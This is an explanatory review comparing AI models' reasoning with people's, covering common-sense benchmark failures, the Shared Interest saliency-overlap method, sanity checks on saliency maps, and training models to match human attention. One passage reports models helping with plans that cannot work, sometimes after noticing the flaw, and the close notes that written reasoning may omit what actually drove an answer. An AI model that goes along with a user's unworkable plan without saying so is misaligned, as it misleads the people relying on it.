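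Models rarely find some very common words in the Spelling Bee. On average, 91% of solvers found "data", but the 39 model configurations that Tuck and Verma tested missed it 94% of the time. Thirty of these were Qwen3 models, which found few words overall. The other nine were configurations of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and even if they had all the successes, they missed "data" at least 73% of the time. The results for "papa" and "loll" were similar. Tuck and Verma suspect that models avoid words with unusual letter patterns, but they did not test this. Practice could also explain part of the gap, since "data" was a solution in five of the 58 puzzles and regular players would have learned to look for it. Both proprietary models are small ones from 2025, so these results don't show whether the largest models of 2026 have the same problem.

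Other weaknesses have largely disappeared. Eight models averaged 95% accuracy on Tang's questions about exponential growth, possibly because models have seen many versions of the classic puzzles. In Amouyal and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored 98% on sentences with two clauses nested inside another, while people scored 32%. GPT-5 still averaged only 47% on garden-path sentences at low reasoning effort, but high effort raised its accuracy to between 81% and 94%, depending on the type of sentence.

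Models still often miss practical requirements that a question doesn't state. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. On average, models correctly answered 40% of Tang's questions of this type, and 40% of those about what someone can see from a particular position. GPT-4o got none of either type right. Newer models do much better on the set as a whole, with GPT-5.4 scoring 70.7% compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o. Tang designed the questions to be trivial for people but did not measure human accuracy.

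*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,145 related questions, each asking for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not give instructions anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 54.8% and GPT-5.5 on 45.5%. The researchers kept the questions that a strong model had failed during development, so these rates do not show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

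Wu and colleagues argue that models have the missing knowledge but fail to apply it. Models could often supply a fact when asked about it without the surrounding task. But the researchers tested this on cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and helped anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did that on 13.5% of the questions, and on another 31.1% it never mentioned the problem. Determining whether it lacked the knowledge in those 31.1% or failed to use it would require asking about the facts separately.

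## Measuring whether a model relies on what people marked

Comparing a classifier's answers with people's can't show that it recognised a boat only by the water around it. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that measures how much the parts of an input that mattered to a model overlap with the parts people marked. The method sorts items by this overlap, so analysts can look for recurring problems across a whole dataset instead of examining heatmaps one at a time.

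### Two sets and three scores

For each item, the method compares two sets of features (pixels in an image or words in a text). G is the set that people marked, and S is the set that a saliency method identifies as important to the model's output. In the ImageNet experiments, G was the pixels inside a box around the labelled object. In the beer review experiments, G was the words in the sentences about one aspect of the beer, such as its aroma.

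Three scores measure the overlap between G and S, where |G ∩ S| is the number of features in both sets and |G ∪ S| is the number in at least one.

ground truth coverage (GTC) = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage (SC) = |G ∩ S| / |S|

intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Suppose people marked 100 pixels, the saliency method selected 50, and 40 pixels are in both sets. GTC is 40/100 = 0.40, so less than half of the pixels people marked mattered to the model's decision. SC is 40/50 = 0.80, so people marked most of the pixels that mattered to the decision. The union contains 100 + 50 − 40 = 110 pixels, so IoU is 40/110 ≈ 0.36.

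Only two of the three scores are independent. The size of the union is always |G| + |S| − |G ∩ S|, because adding the two sets counts the shared features twice. Dividing this by |G ∩ S| gives

1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1

In the example, 2.5 + 1.25 − 1 = 2.75, and 1/2.75 ≈ 0.36. (If the sets share nothing, all three scores are 0 and the formula does not apply.)

IoU can therefore never exceed the smaller of the other two scores. A high IoU requires both to be high, but a low IoU doesn't show which one is low. An IoU of 0.5 could mean that the model relied on half of the marked region and nothing else (GTC 0.5, SC 1), or on the whole region plus an equally large area outside it (GTC 1, SC 0.5). These cases need different follow-up, so an evaluator should report GTC and SC even when IoU is the main metric.

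Unlike kappa, none of the scores corrects for chance. Pixels selected at random will have an SC of about 0.60 if the box fills 60% of the picture, and about 0.05 if it fills 5%. Kappa's correction, (SC − chance) / (1 − chance), would turn an SC of 0.80 into 0.50 for the large box and 0.79 for the small one. Even the corrected score could be too high, because photographers tend to put objects in the centre and a saliency map may highlight the centre for other reasons. An evaluator could get a more realistic chance level by comparing each saliency map with the box from a different picture.

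Overlap also doesn't show whether the two sets represent reasoning. DFKI, a German AI research centre, classes agreement with human annotations as a test of an explanation's plausibility, not its fidelity to the model.

### Turning a heatmap into a set

Most saliency methods give every feature a score, so an analyst has to decide which scores are high enough to put a feature in S. Boggust and colleagues used several rules.

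For the ImageNet patterns, they used LIME, which repeatedly hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. LIME scored small regions of similar neighbouring pixels, and S consisted of the five regions that most supported the classifier's answer. Another saliency method, vanilla gradients, measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. For this method, S contained the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's mean score.

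For the beer reviews, they added words in order of importance until the model made its original prediction from those words alone with 85% confidence. This gives a small set that is sufficient for the prediction, but not always the smallest one, because a few lower-ranked words together might have been enough. Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), another method in the paper, aims for minimal sets and outputs them directly, but it still depends on a confidence level, also set to 85%.

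The choice of rule can change the scores considerably. The table continues the invented example with 100 marked pixels. Every row uses the same heatmap, but the threshold gets looser from one row to the next.

| Pixels in S | Of these, marked by people | GTC | SC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

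The model appears to rely on a small part of the object in the top row, and on the whole object and a lot of background in the bottom row. GTC can't fall as the threshold loosens, because loosening it never removes pixels from S. SC usually falls, because the highest-scoring pixels are the most likely to be on the object. IoU rises and then falls. Boggust and colleagues found that stricter thresholds lowered GTC and IoU and raised SC on vehicle images, as in the upper rows of the table.

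Rules that fix the size of S also limit how high GTC can be for large objects. If S always contains 50 pixels, an object of 500 pixels can't have a GTC above 0.10, even if every salient pixel lies on it. Boggust and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold based on saliency values or on the model's output when the marked regions vary greatly in size. Fixed sizes are less of a problem for standardised medical images. The five-region LIME rule comes close to fixing the size of S, so it could make a model appear to use only part of an object just because the object is large.

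One option they illustrate is to select exactly as many features as people marked. GTC and SC are then always equal because they have the same denominator. This makes IoU easy to interpret, but the scores no longer distinguish a model that uses part of an object from one that also uses the background.

### The eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues found eight patterns by sorting and inspecting items, then looked for them in other datasets and models. Each pattern pairs one of four score profiles with a right or wrong answer. The examples below come from their ImageNet experiments. The last column lists their suggestions along with checks that follow from the examples.

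| Pattern | Answer | Scores | Example | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | "Trailer truck", based on almost everything in the truck's box | Whether another saliency method gives the same result |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High SC, low GTC | "Tractor", based mostly on a tyre | Tractors whose tyres are hidden |
| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | "Snowmobile", based on a helmet | Snowmobiles without helmets, and helmets without snowmobiles |
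| Context dependent | Right | High GTC, low SC | "Streetcar", based on the streetcar and the tracks | Streetcars with no visible tracks |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | A "moped" classified as a "motor scooter" | Whether both labels are acceptable |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | A "shopping cart" classified as a "whippet", based on the faces of two dogs in the cart | Whether the marked region contains another object |
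| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | A "moped" classified as a "church", based on a church in the background | Whether the picture has a second valid label |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | A "trailer truck" classified as a "harvester", based partly on a field next to it | Trucks with and without fields nearby |

The four patterns with right answers are the method's main addition to a comparison of errors. Accuracy and error consistency count the tractor, the snowmobile and the streetcar simply as successes. But the model would probably get the snowmobile wrong if the rider wore no helmet, and an evaluator who checks only wrong answers would miss this weakness until the model was given such a picture.

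Three of the four wrong answers arguably come from problems with the dataset. "Motor scooter" may be another name for a moped, and the pictures do contain whippets and a church. Boggust and colleagues note that known flaws of ImageNet include ambiguous labels and single labels for pictures with several objects. An analyst should therefore check the label before treating any of these patterns as a fault in the model.

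The whippet example also shows that a high SC doesn't mean the model relied on the labelled object. The dogs sit in the cart, so their faces are inside the box around it. A mask that traced the cart and left out the dogs would have given a much lower SC and probably changed the case from an "insufficient subset" to a "distractor".

In the beer reviews, the model had to predict the reviewer's aroma rating. In one correct prediction, a case of "sufficient context", an important word was "zilch", which described the taste. Boggust and colleagues suggest that aroma and taste ratings tend to go together, so a model can predict one from words about the other. Such a model would probably do worse on beers that smell good and taste bad. In an "insufficient subset" case, the model relied on "vague" and "odor" and predicted 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the rating was 0.6. The important words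 did not include the more positive "caramel malt" or "noble hops".

With ratings, the analyst also has to choose how close a prediction must be to count as right. Boggust and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.05, so a prediction that is off by 0.06 belongs to one of the four error patterns. With a slightly wider margin, it would belong to the corresponding pattern for right answers.

### Where the definitions overlap

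The descriptions in the table do not assign every item to exactly one pattern. In the 100-pixel example, SC was 0.80, GTC 0.40 and IoU 0.36. If the model's answer was right and scores above 0.5 count as high, the item is a "sufficient subset" because its SC is high and its GTC is low, but it is also "sufficient context" because its IoU is low.

This is a general problem, because IoU can't exceed GTC or SC. If all three scores have the same cut-off, every "sufficient subset" or "context dependent" item also meets the definition of "sufficient context", and every "insufficient subset" or "context confusion" item is also a "distractor". The tractor recognised by its tyre would then be in the same group as the snowmobile recognised by a helmet, although only the snowmobile answer depended on something outside the marked object.

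Other cut-offs create different problems. If "high" means at least 0.7 and "low" at most 0.3, the 100-pixel example fits no pattern. If each score has its own cut-off, an item can be both "human aligned" and a "sufficient subset". For example, if all of S lies inside G and covers 55% of it, then SC is 1 and both GTC and IoU are 0.55. An analyst who counts an IoU above 0.5 as high and a GTC below 0.6 as low would put the item in both groups.

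Boggust and colleagues say that what counts as a "high" or "low" score depends on the saliency method and the threshold, and that analysts should choose cut-offs from the distribution of scores. They set no universal cut-offs, and the README for the released *Shared Interest* code contains none either. Counts of the eight patterns are therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst reports the cut-off rule used.

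Choosing cut-offs from each model's score distribution works for finding examples to inspect but not for comparing models. If "high" means the top quarter of a model's IoU scores, every model will have about a quarter of its items in that group, even a model whose saliency maps barely overlap the marked regions. To compare two models, or one model before and after a repair, an evaluator needs to set the cut-offs in advance and use the same ones for both.

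A simple way to remove the overlap is to classify items by GTC and SC alone:

| | SC high | SC low |
|---|---|---|
| **GTC high** | Human aligned or confuser | Context dependent or context confusion |
| **GTC low** | Sufficient subset or insufficient subset | Sufficient context or distractor |

In each cell, the first pattern applies to right answers and the second to wrong ones. Every item now has exactly one pattern, and "sufficient context" contains only items where the model used little of the marked region and much of what it used lay outside. However, the definition of "human aligned" is looser, because an item with an IoU of only 0.33 can qualify when the cut-off for both scores is 0.5.

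The patterns still depend on the saliency threshold under this rule. If the model's answer is right and the cut-off is 0.5, the first two rows of the earlier threshold table would be "sufficient subset", the third "human aligned" and the fourth "context dependent", all from the same heatmap.

The paper describes the method as robust to the choice of threshold, in the sense that useful examples of the patterns turn up under many different rules. This is a weak test, because a large dataset will usually contain an example of each pattern under almost any rule. A stronger test would measure how many items keep the same pattern when the rule changes. An analyst can do this without new human data, and should do so before treating a group of items as a finding about the model.

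### Changing the saliency method

Scores also depend on which saliency method produces the map. Vanilla gradients often select scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM, which uses activity in a late layer of the network, produces continuous regions. Boggust and colleagues found that continuous regions often score higher, so they advise against comparing scores from different methods.

In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) tested whether the choice of method also affects comparisons between models. They applied the three scores to two convolutional networks and two transformers, using 100 ImageNet pictures, five from each of 20 categories. For G, they used people's combined markings of the important regions instead of object boxes. The table shows the average IoU and SC with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions of an image.

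| Model | Type | IoU, XRAI | IoU, Grad-CAM | SC, XRAI | SC, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.463 | 0.411 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 | 0.435 | 0.466 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 | 0.271 | 0.273 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 | 0.255 | 0.511 |

Swin had the lowest IoU of the models with XRAI and the highest with Grad-CAM, although the model, the pictures and the human markings were the same. An evaluator who used only XRAI could conclude that Swin relies on what people marked less than the other models do, while one who used only Grad-CAM could conclude the opposite.

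The results clearly support the claim in the paper's abstract that convolutional networks matched people better than transformers did with XRAI, but not its claim that transformers matched people better with Grad-CAM. With Grad-CAM, one transformer came first and the other last, and the two convolutional networks averaged slightly higher than the two transformers (0.20 compared with 0.18). The difference between Swin and ResNet-101 was not statistically significant.

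A stricter threshold may partly explain Swin's low XRAI score, but XRAI and Grad-CAM probably also selected different parts of the pictures. The paper does not report how it turned the maps into sets, but the scores can be used to estimate the sets' relative sizes. GTC divided by SC equals |S| divided by |G|, and the ratio of Swin's average scores was 0.43 with XRAI and 0.68 with Grad-CAM. The XRAI sets were therefore probably smaller, which limits IoU. But a stricter threshold alone would usually raise SC, and Swin's SC was only half as high with XRAI as with Grad-CAM.

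Even the highest IoU in the table, 0.264, is hard to judge without knowing the IoU between different people's markings, which would serve as a ceiling. Calculating that would require each person's markings separately instead of a combined mask.

More recent work suggests that the choice of method matters most for background features, which half of the eight patterns depend on. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) compares two rules from game theory for dividing credit among the regions of a picture. The Shapley rule gives each region its average contribution over all orders in which the regions could be added. The Core rule divides the credit so that, as far as possible, no group of regions gets less than it achieves on its own. The paper examines contextual distractors, which are regions that support a prediction in some contexts and count against it in others.

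The Shapley rule gave these regions more credit than the Core rule in 82.5% of cases for ResNet-50 and 80.6% for a vision transformer. For randomly chosen regions, the Core rule gave more credit on average, so the Shapley rule does not simply give higher scores in general. The same prediction could therefore look "context dependent" under one rule and "human aligned" under the other. How often this happens would depend on the threshold, because a region changes the pattern only if its extra credit brings it into S.

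### Scores without a threshold

Other researchers avoid the conversion step by comparing the heatmap directly with what people marked. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses all saliency precision, which measures how much of a map's total saliency falls inside the regions that experts marked. This score is a continuous counterpart of SC.

SC and the share of total saliency inside the marked region can differ widely. Suppose 40 pixels inside the region have a saliency of 1 each and 800 pixels outside it have a saliency of 0.05 each. A threshold of one standard deviation above the mean (about 0.30) keeps only the 40 pixels inside, so SC is 1. But the pixels inside and outside the region each have a total saliency of 40, so only half of the total is inside. Thresholding is appropriate if the faint values are noise, but if the model combines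 weak evidence from the whole picture, thresholding hides this.

The same study also calculates annotation coverage, the share of the experts' boxes in which the map highlights any part. This is more lenient than GTC but useful for scans with several abnormalities. If a scan has two equally large abnormalities, GTC is 0.5 whether the map highlights half of each or all of one and none of the other. Annotation coverage is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

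*Attention IoU* (2025), a study of bias in classifiers trained on celebrity photographs, extends IoU to continuous maps by weighting each part of the overlap by its strength. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap, and it doesn't change if all the values in a map double. The score can also be used to compare two heatmaps, for example to see whether the regions that matter for one attribute also matter for another.

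Human annotations can also be continuous. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) compared saliency maps with maps of human attention, without choosing a threshold, and reported that this worked better as an evaluation than using the object's outline. *Shared Interest* gives a reason to expect this. People may need only a dog's face to recognise the dog, so an outline of the whole dog marks too much. They may recognise a black disc as a hockey puck only because of the ice around it, which an outline of the puck leaves out.

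*There is More to Attention* (2025) took a similar approach with 1,000 pictures from a dataset that substitutes mouse movements for eye movements. One of its measures is the ordinary correlation between the two maps. Such data show what attracts people's attention, which isn't necessarily what they would use to justify a label. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants instead marked the parts of seven artworks relevant to a given term, such as "convex mirror". They also ranked maps from seven saliency methods, so researchers can check whether people prefer the maps with the highest overlap.

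Continuous scores remove one arbitrary choice, but they still depend on the saliency method, and assigning items to the eight patterns still requires cut-offs for "high" and "low". An analyst looking for suspicious items may only need to rank the items by a continuous score and start with the lowest.

### From single items to whole models

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) combined the scores for many items into one number per model, which evaluators can report alongside accuracy. They computed it for nearly 200 image classifiers, using several saliency methods, and used it to detect reliance on misleading cues and differences between nearly identical models.

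In a poster, Boggust, Bang and Satyanarayan describe two highly accurate models that decide whether a person in a photograph is smiling. One relied heavily on the mouth, while the other hardly used it and relied more on other parts of the face. If people had marked only the mouth, the second model would score badly. This would not prove it is worse, because a smile also changes the cheeks and the area around the eyes. But the two models may fail on different photographs, for example when someone covers their mouth.

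Averaging IoU over all items also hides the patterns that the original method was meant to find. One model could have an IoU of 0.9 on half of the items and 0.1 on the other half, while another has 0.5 on every item. Both average 0.5, but only the first has a distinct group of items for an analyst to investigate. The average is therefore more useful for choosing between models than for diagnosing a particular model.

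Marked regions also can't show whether an error was reasonable. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Abstraction Alignment* by comparing a model's uncertainty with a graph of how people relate concepts. Suppose one model splits its probability between "moped" and "motor scooter", and another splits it between "moped" and "church". If the graph places mopeds and scooters under "motor vehicle", the first model is certain that the picture shows a motor vehicle, so the human categories account for its uncertainty but not for the second model's. In evaluations with experts, the method distinguished errors that had seemed similar. It needs no marked regions, but it doesn't show which part of the picture led to the error.

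## Whether saliency maps and annotations represent reasoning

Using overlap scores to compare reasoning relies on saliency maps showing what the model used and annotations showing what people used. If either does this poorly, the overlap may reveal little about how the model or people reach their answers.

### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. After each step, the researchers recomputed the map for the same picture and compared it with the trained network's map.

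Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from Guided BackProp did not. Guided BackProp is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided BackProp with Grad-CAM, also failed.

Integrated Gradients, the method behind the beer review patterns in *Shared Interest*, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input image. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores changed, so the rank correlation between the signed maps quickly fell to zero. An analyst who only viewed the map, or only compared absolute values, would miss this change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*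 (2019) found a similarly persistent outline with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels.

Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure and the pictures. By structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp passed. A photograph of a single object may contain only one thing to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

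A saliency map that doesn't change when the network's weights change can't describe what the network learned. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map that does change may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built pairs of networks that always give the same answers. They added a constant to every pixel in one network's input pictures and adjusted that network's first layer to cancel it out.

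For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and 3 and receives a black pixel (0) and a white pixel (1). Its output is 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. A method called gradient × input multiplies each weight by its pixel's value, so the scores are 0 and 3. If we instead code black as −1 and white as 0, and add 5 to the neuron's output to compensate, the output is still −2 + 0 + 5 = 3, but the scores are now −2 and 0. The method now gives the white pixel no importance, although the neuron's output for every picture is the same as before.

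On handwritten digits, gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros all produced different maps for the two networks. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed this test because they depend on the weights, which were identical, though Guided BackProp failed the original weight test. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

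Part of this failure occurs because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. With a baseline of zeros, the picture is therefore compared with a different reference in each coding, so it is reasonable for the maps to differ. Even so, the choice of baseline can change which pixels count as salient, so analysts who report overlap scores should also report the baseline.

### Whether maps follow the model or the picture

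In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined a cue that some networks had learned to use and others had not. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, which made it a useful cue. In another, half of the pictures of each animal had it, and in a third, none did.

The networks trained on the first set used the watermark as a clue. Their ability to separate cats from dogs, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in images of both animals. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on every test set.

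The maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. When a watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, whichever set the network had learned from. Across all three training settings, whether a watermark was present explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio of the area's importance to the average. Whether the network had trained on the informative or the balanced watermark explained only 2% to 3%.

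A method isn't necessarily wrong to assign importance to an uninformative watermark, because a network may need to detect the watermark to discount it. But an analyst can't use a method that gives nearly the same score in both cases to tell whether the watermark is a shortcut. The experiment also used absolute values, which discard the signs that changed in the weight test. Signed maps might distinguish the networks better, although Boggust and colleagues also used absolute values for vanilla gradients.

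This matters for overlap scores because photographed objects often have strong edges and stand out from the background. A map that follows visible structure would fall largely inside the object's box even if the model relied on something else, so the item could count as "human aligned". The finding may not extend to the ImageNet patterns in *Shared Interest*, because those patterns were found using LIME, which Clark and colleagues did not test. They did not test Grad-CAM either.

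### Removing pixels to test a map

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether a map reflects what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. Researchers often test this by changing the input. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the highest-scoring features, and "sufficiency" is the drop after keeping only those features.

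Suppose a model gives "boat" a probability of 0.90 and the map highlights only the boat. If covering the boat lowers the probability to 0.85, comprehensiveness is 0.05. If the boat alone gives 0.88, the sufficiency drop is 0.02. The map shows enough evidence for the answer but omits other evidence, perhaps the water, that would also have been enough. An overlap score would make this model look safe. The map is unfaithful by the definition in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which requires a map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

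According to the same paper, the results of removal tests depend on how much is removed at a time, what replaces it, and whether the evaluator tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. A picture with a grey patch may also confuse a model because it looks unlike the training pictures. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues addressed this by retraining networks on pictures without the supposedly important pixels. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. However, a retrained network may rely on evidence that the original never used, so this result does not directly test the original network.

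A saliency map that fits tightly around an object can be less faithful to the model than a looser one. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. When the network was given only the Grad-CAM++ region, its confidence fell by 97% on average. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since a smaller region keeps less of the image. But the tighter map would probably have had more of its area inside a human outline of the hand, so choosing a method by its overlap with human annotations could favour the less faithful one.

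If a model gives the same answer on an altered picture, that does not prove that the saliency map is right. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the model may reach that answer through different internal features, and therefore compares the model's internal activity on the original and altered pictures.

### What the reply in *Shared Interest* leaves open

Boggust and colleagues accept that an inaccurate map will make their scores inaccurate. They reply that the scores work with any saliency method and will improve as those methods improve. This is true, but an analyst still has to choose a method today, and can't tell from the scores whether a low overlap comes from the model or from the map. Testing more pictures won't help the analyst tell them apart if the map has the same bias on every picture.

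High overlap can't validate the saliency method either. In one case study, a developer of SIS saw that most of the words SIS selected fell inside the human annotation and took this as a sign that it was capturing meaningful information. That inference assumes the model itself relies on the right words.

Boggust and colleagues suggest repeating the randomisation tests with overlap scores. An analyst could calculate saliency coverage for the trained network and for a copy with random weights. If the score barely changes, it reflects the pictures more than the model. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) measures faithfulness separately from overlap with annotated parts, which is another useful precaution.

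### What different annotations record

A box around a dog or a hockey puck can mark more or less than people need to recognise it. If we scored people the way we score models, they would therefore not always count as "human aligned". Other kinds of annotation come closer to what people use, but each has gaps.

| Data | What it records | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Where the labelled object is | Includes parts nobody needs and leaves out useful context |
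| Eye tracking | Where people look during a task | Includes places they looked at and rejected |
| Click map | What people think would help a partner recognise the object | May differ from what they use themselves |
| Highlighted text | Which passage concerns the answer | Includes filler words and may miss relevant passages |

In the beer reviews, people marked whole sentences, so even a model that picked out every informative word would have low ground truth coverage. The SIS developer also found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations, which would make a sensible model appear to rely on irrelevant text.

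Eye tracking records the search for an answer as well as the evidence for it. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched for something in a picture. They note that a person may look somewhere to inspect a detail, rule out a distractor, or check something again. Someone looking for a friend in a crowd will look at many strangers, and a map of where their eyes rested would mark the strangers as important.

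Click maps come from games in which one player selects the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. These parts gradually appear on a blank canvas while a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and a neural network in the much larger ClickMe, so ClickMe players may learn to click what helps the network. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) found that Clicktionary maps were at best weakly related to maps of what draws attention in a picture, so a model could match people's clicks without matching their gaze.

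### Click maps compared with 84 networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. People mostly clicked animals' faces and the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel. The networks' maps included more background. The closest match, DenseNet121, reached only 38% of the agreement between two groups of people.

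Half of the networks did no better than using the average of all the click maps for every picture. People tend to click near the centre, so this average matches the clicks on many pictures fairly well.

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the more accurate ones tended to have less human-like saliency maps. Noisy gradients could have contributed to this, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found the same trade-off with much coarser maps, so smoothing doesn't remove the trade-off.

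Fel and colleagues also tested how people use the clicked parts. They showed 199 participants pictures with 1% to 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to view each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. They plotted accuracy against the share of important pixels shown. More accurate networks again tended to resemble people less. This is stronger evidence than the map comparison because it is based on answers and needs no saliency method.

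### Training models to attend where people do

The same team then trained four networks to classify pictures while keeping their gradient maps close to the click maps. A vision transformer's agreement with the click maps rose from 29% to 73% of the human level, and its accuracy improved by 4%. EfficientNetB0's maps became human-like, but its accuracy hardly improved.

Training directly rewarded map agreement, so its increase is unsurprising. The transformer's accuracy curve also became more human-like, although training had not rewarded this. But the test pictures showed the parts people had clicked in Clicktionary, and training had made the network more sensitive to the parts people clicked in ClickMe. The improvement might be smaller if the parts were chosen another way.

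In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer to match maps of where people looked. The model's attention maps became more human-like than those of a control model trained on maps from the wrong pictures, while its accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks. Knights presents this as a way to make attention more human-like without losing accuracy. Another possibility is that these attention maps have little influence on the model's answers, in which case changing them would neither harm nor help the model much.

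The same approach failed on ResNet-50. The correlation between the model's maps and human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to this training, but Fel and colleagues improved both measures on a ResNet-50 with a different procedure. The failure may therefore be due more to the procedure than to a limitation of convolutional networks.

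Sarch and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write reasoning steps that each refer to a point in the picture. A larger model wrote the training examples under different instructions for using the recorded gaze. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and the required format, but not matching human gaze.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Gaze alignment | Accuracy after RL | Gaze alignment after RL |
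|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, from the wrong trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Fixations with people's spoken comments | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

Gaze alignment measures how well the model's points predict where people looked. A score of 1 bit means the prediction gives the places people looked twice the probability, on average, that an even spread over the picture would. One half of the human data predicts the other half with a score of 1.97 bits.

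Using gaze as an optional guide made the model slightly more accurate at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no more accurate than the model trained without gaze data. It was still 0.16 bits closer to human gaze. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model without gaze data 0.28 bits closer, so learning to answer correctly increased the similarity to human gaze more than the gaze data did.

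Requiring a comment on every fixation lowered accuracy to about 56%, whether the fixations came from the right trial or the wrong one. The low accuracy therefore probably comes more from the rigid format than from where people looked.

Other results also suggest that accuracy and human-like attention do not always increase together. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), gaze training raised the share of a model's ten most attended regions that people also looked at from 42% to 68%, and the paper credits this for better performance. However, *EVA* (2026), which studies models that look at a picture in a series of glimpses, reports that stronger visual features can raise accuracy but make the sequence of glimpses less human-like. A model that can recognise an object from almost any glimpse gains less from choosing the next one carefully.

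A changed saliency map doesn't prove that the model uses different evidence. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which trains a vision-language model by rewarding aligned saliency maps, tested for this by adding noise to parts of the picture. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise covered the foreground, and less when it covered the background. This supports the claim that training changed what the model relied on.

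It is unclear whether such training makes a model's errors more human-like. Fel and colleagues' accuracy curves come closest to testing this, but two observers can have the same curve and fail on different pictures. A direct test would measure the model's error consistency with people on the same items before and after training.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Language models can also write out their reasoning, which may include facts and intermediate steps that a saliency map can't represent. For example, a model might write that a boat must be present because the picture shows water, whereas a map could only highlight the water. But a saliency method calculates its scores from the model's activity or its responses to changed inputs, while written reasoning is part of the model's output. Like the text a person highlights, written reasoning is an account of what supports an answer, and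 it can leave out what actually led to that answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because the model generates each word from the text that precedes it. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. Even when the reasoning comes first, the model might have given the same answer without it.

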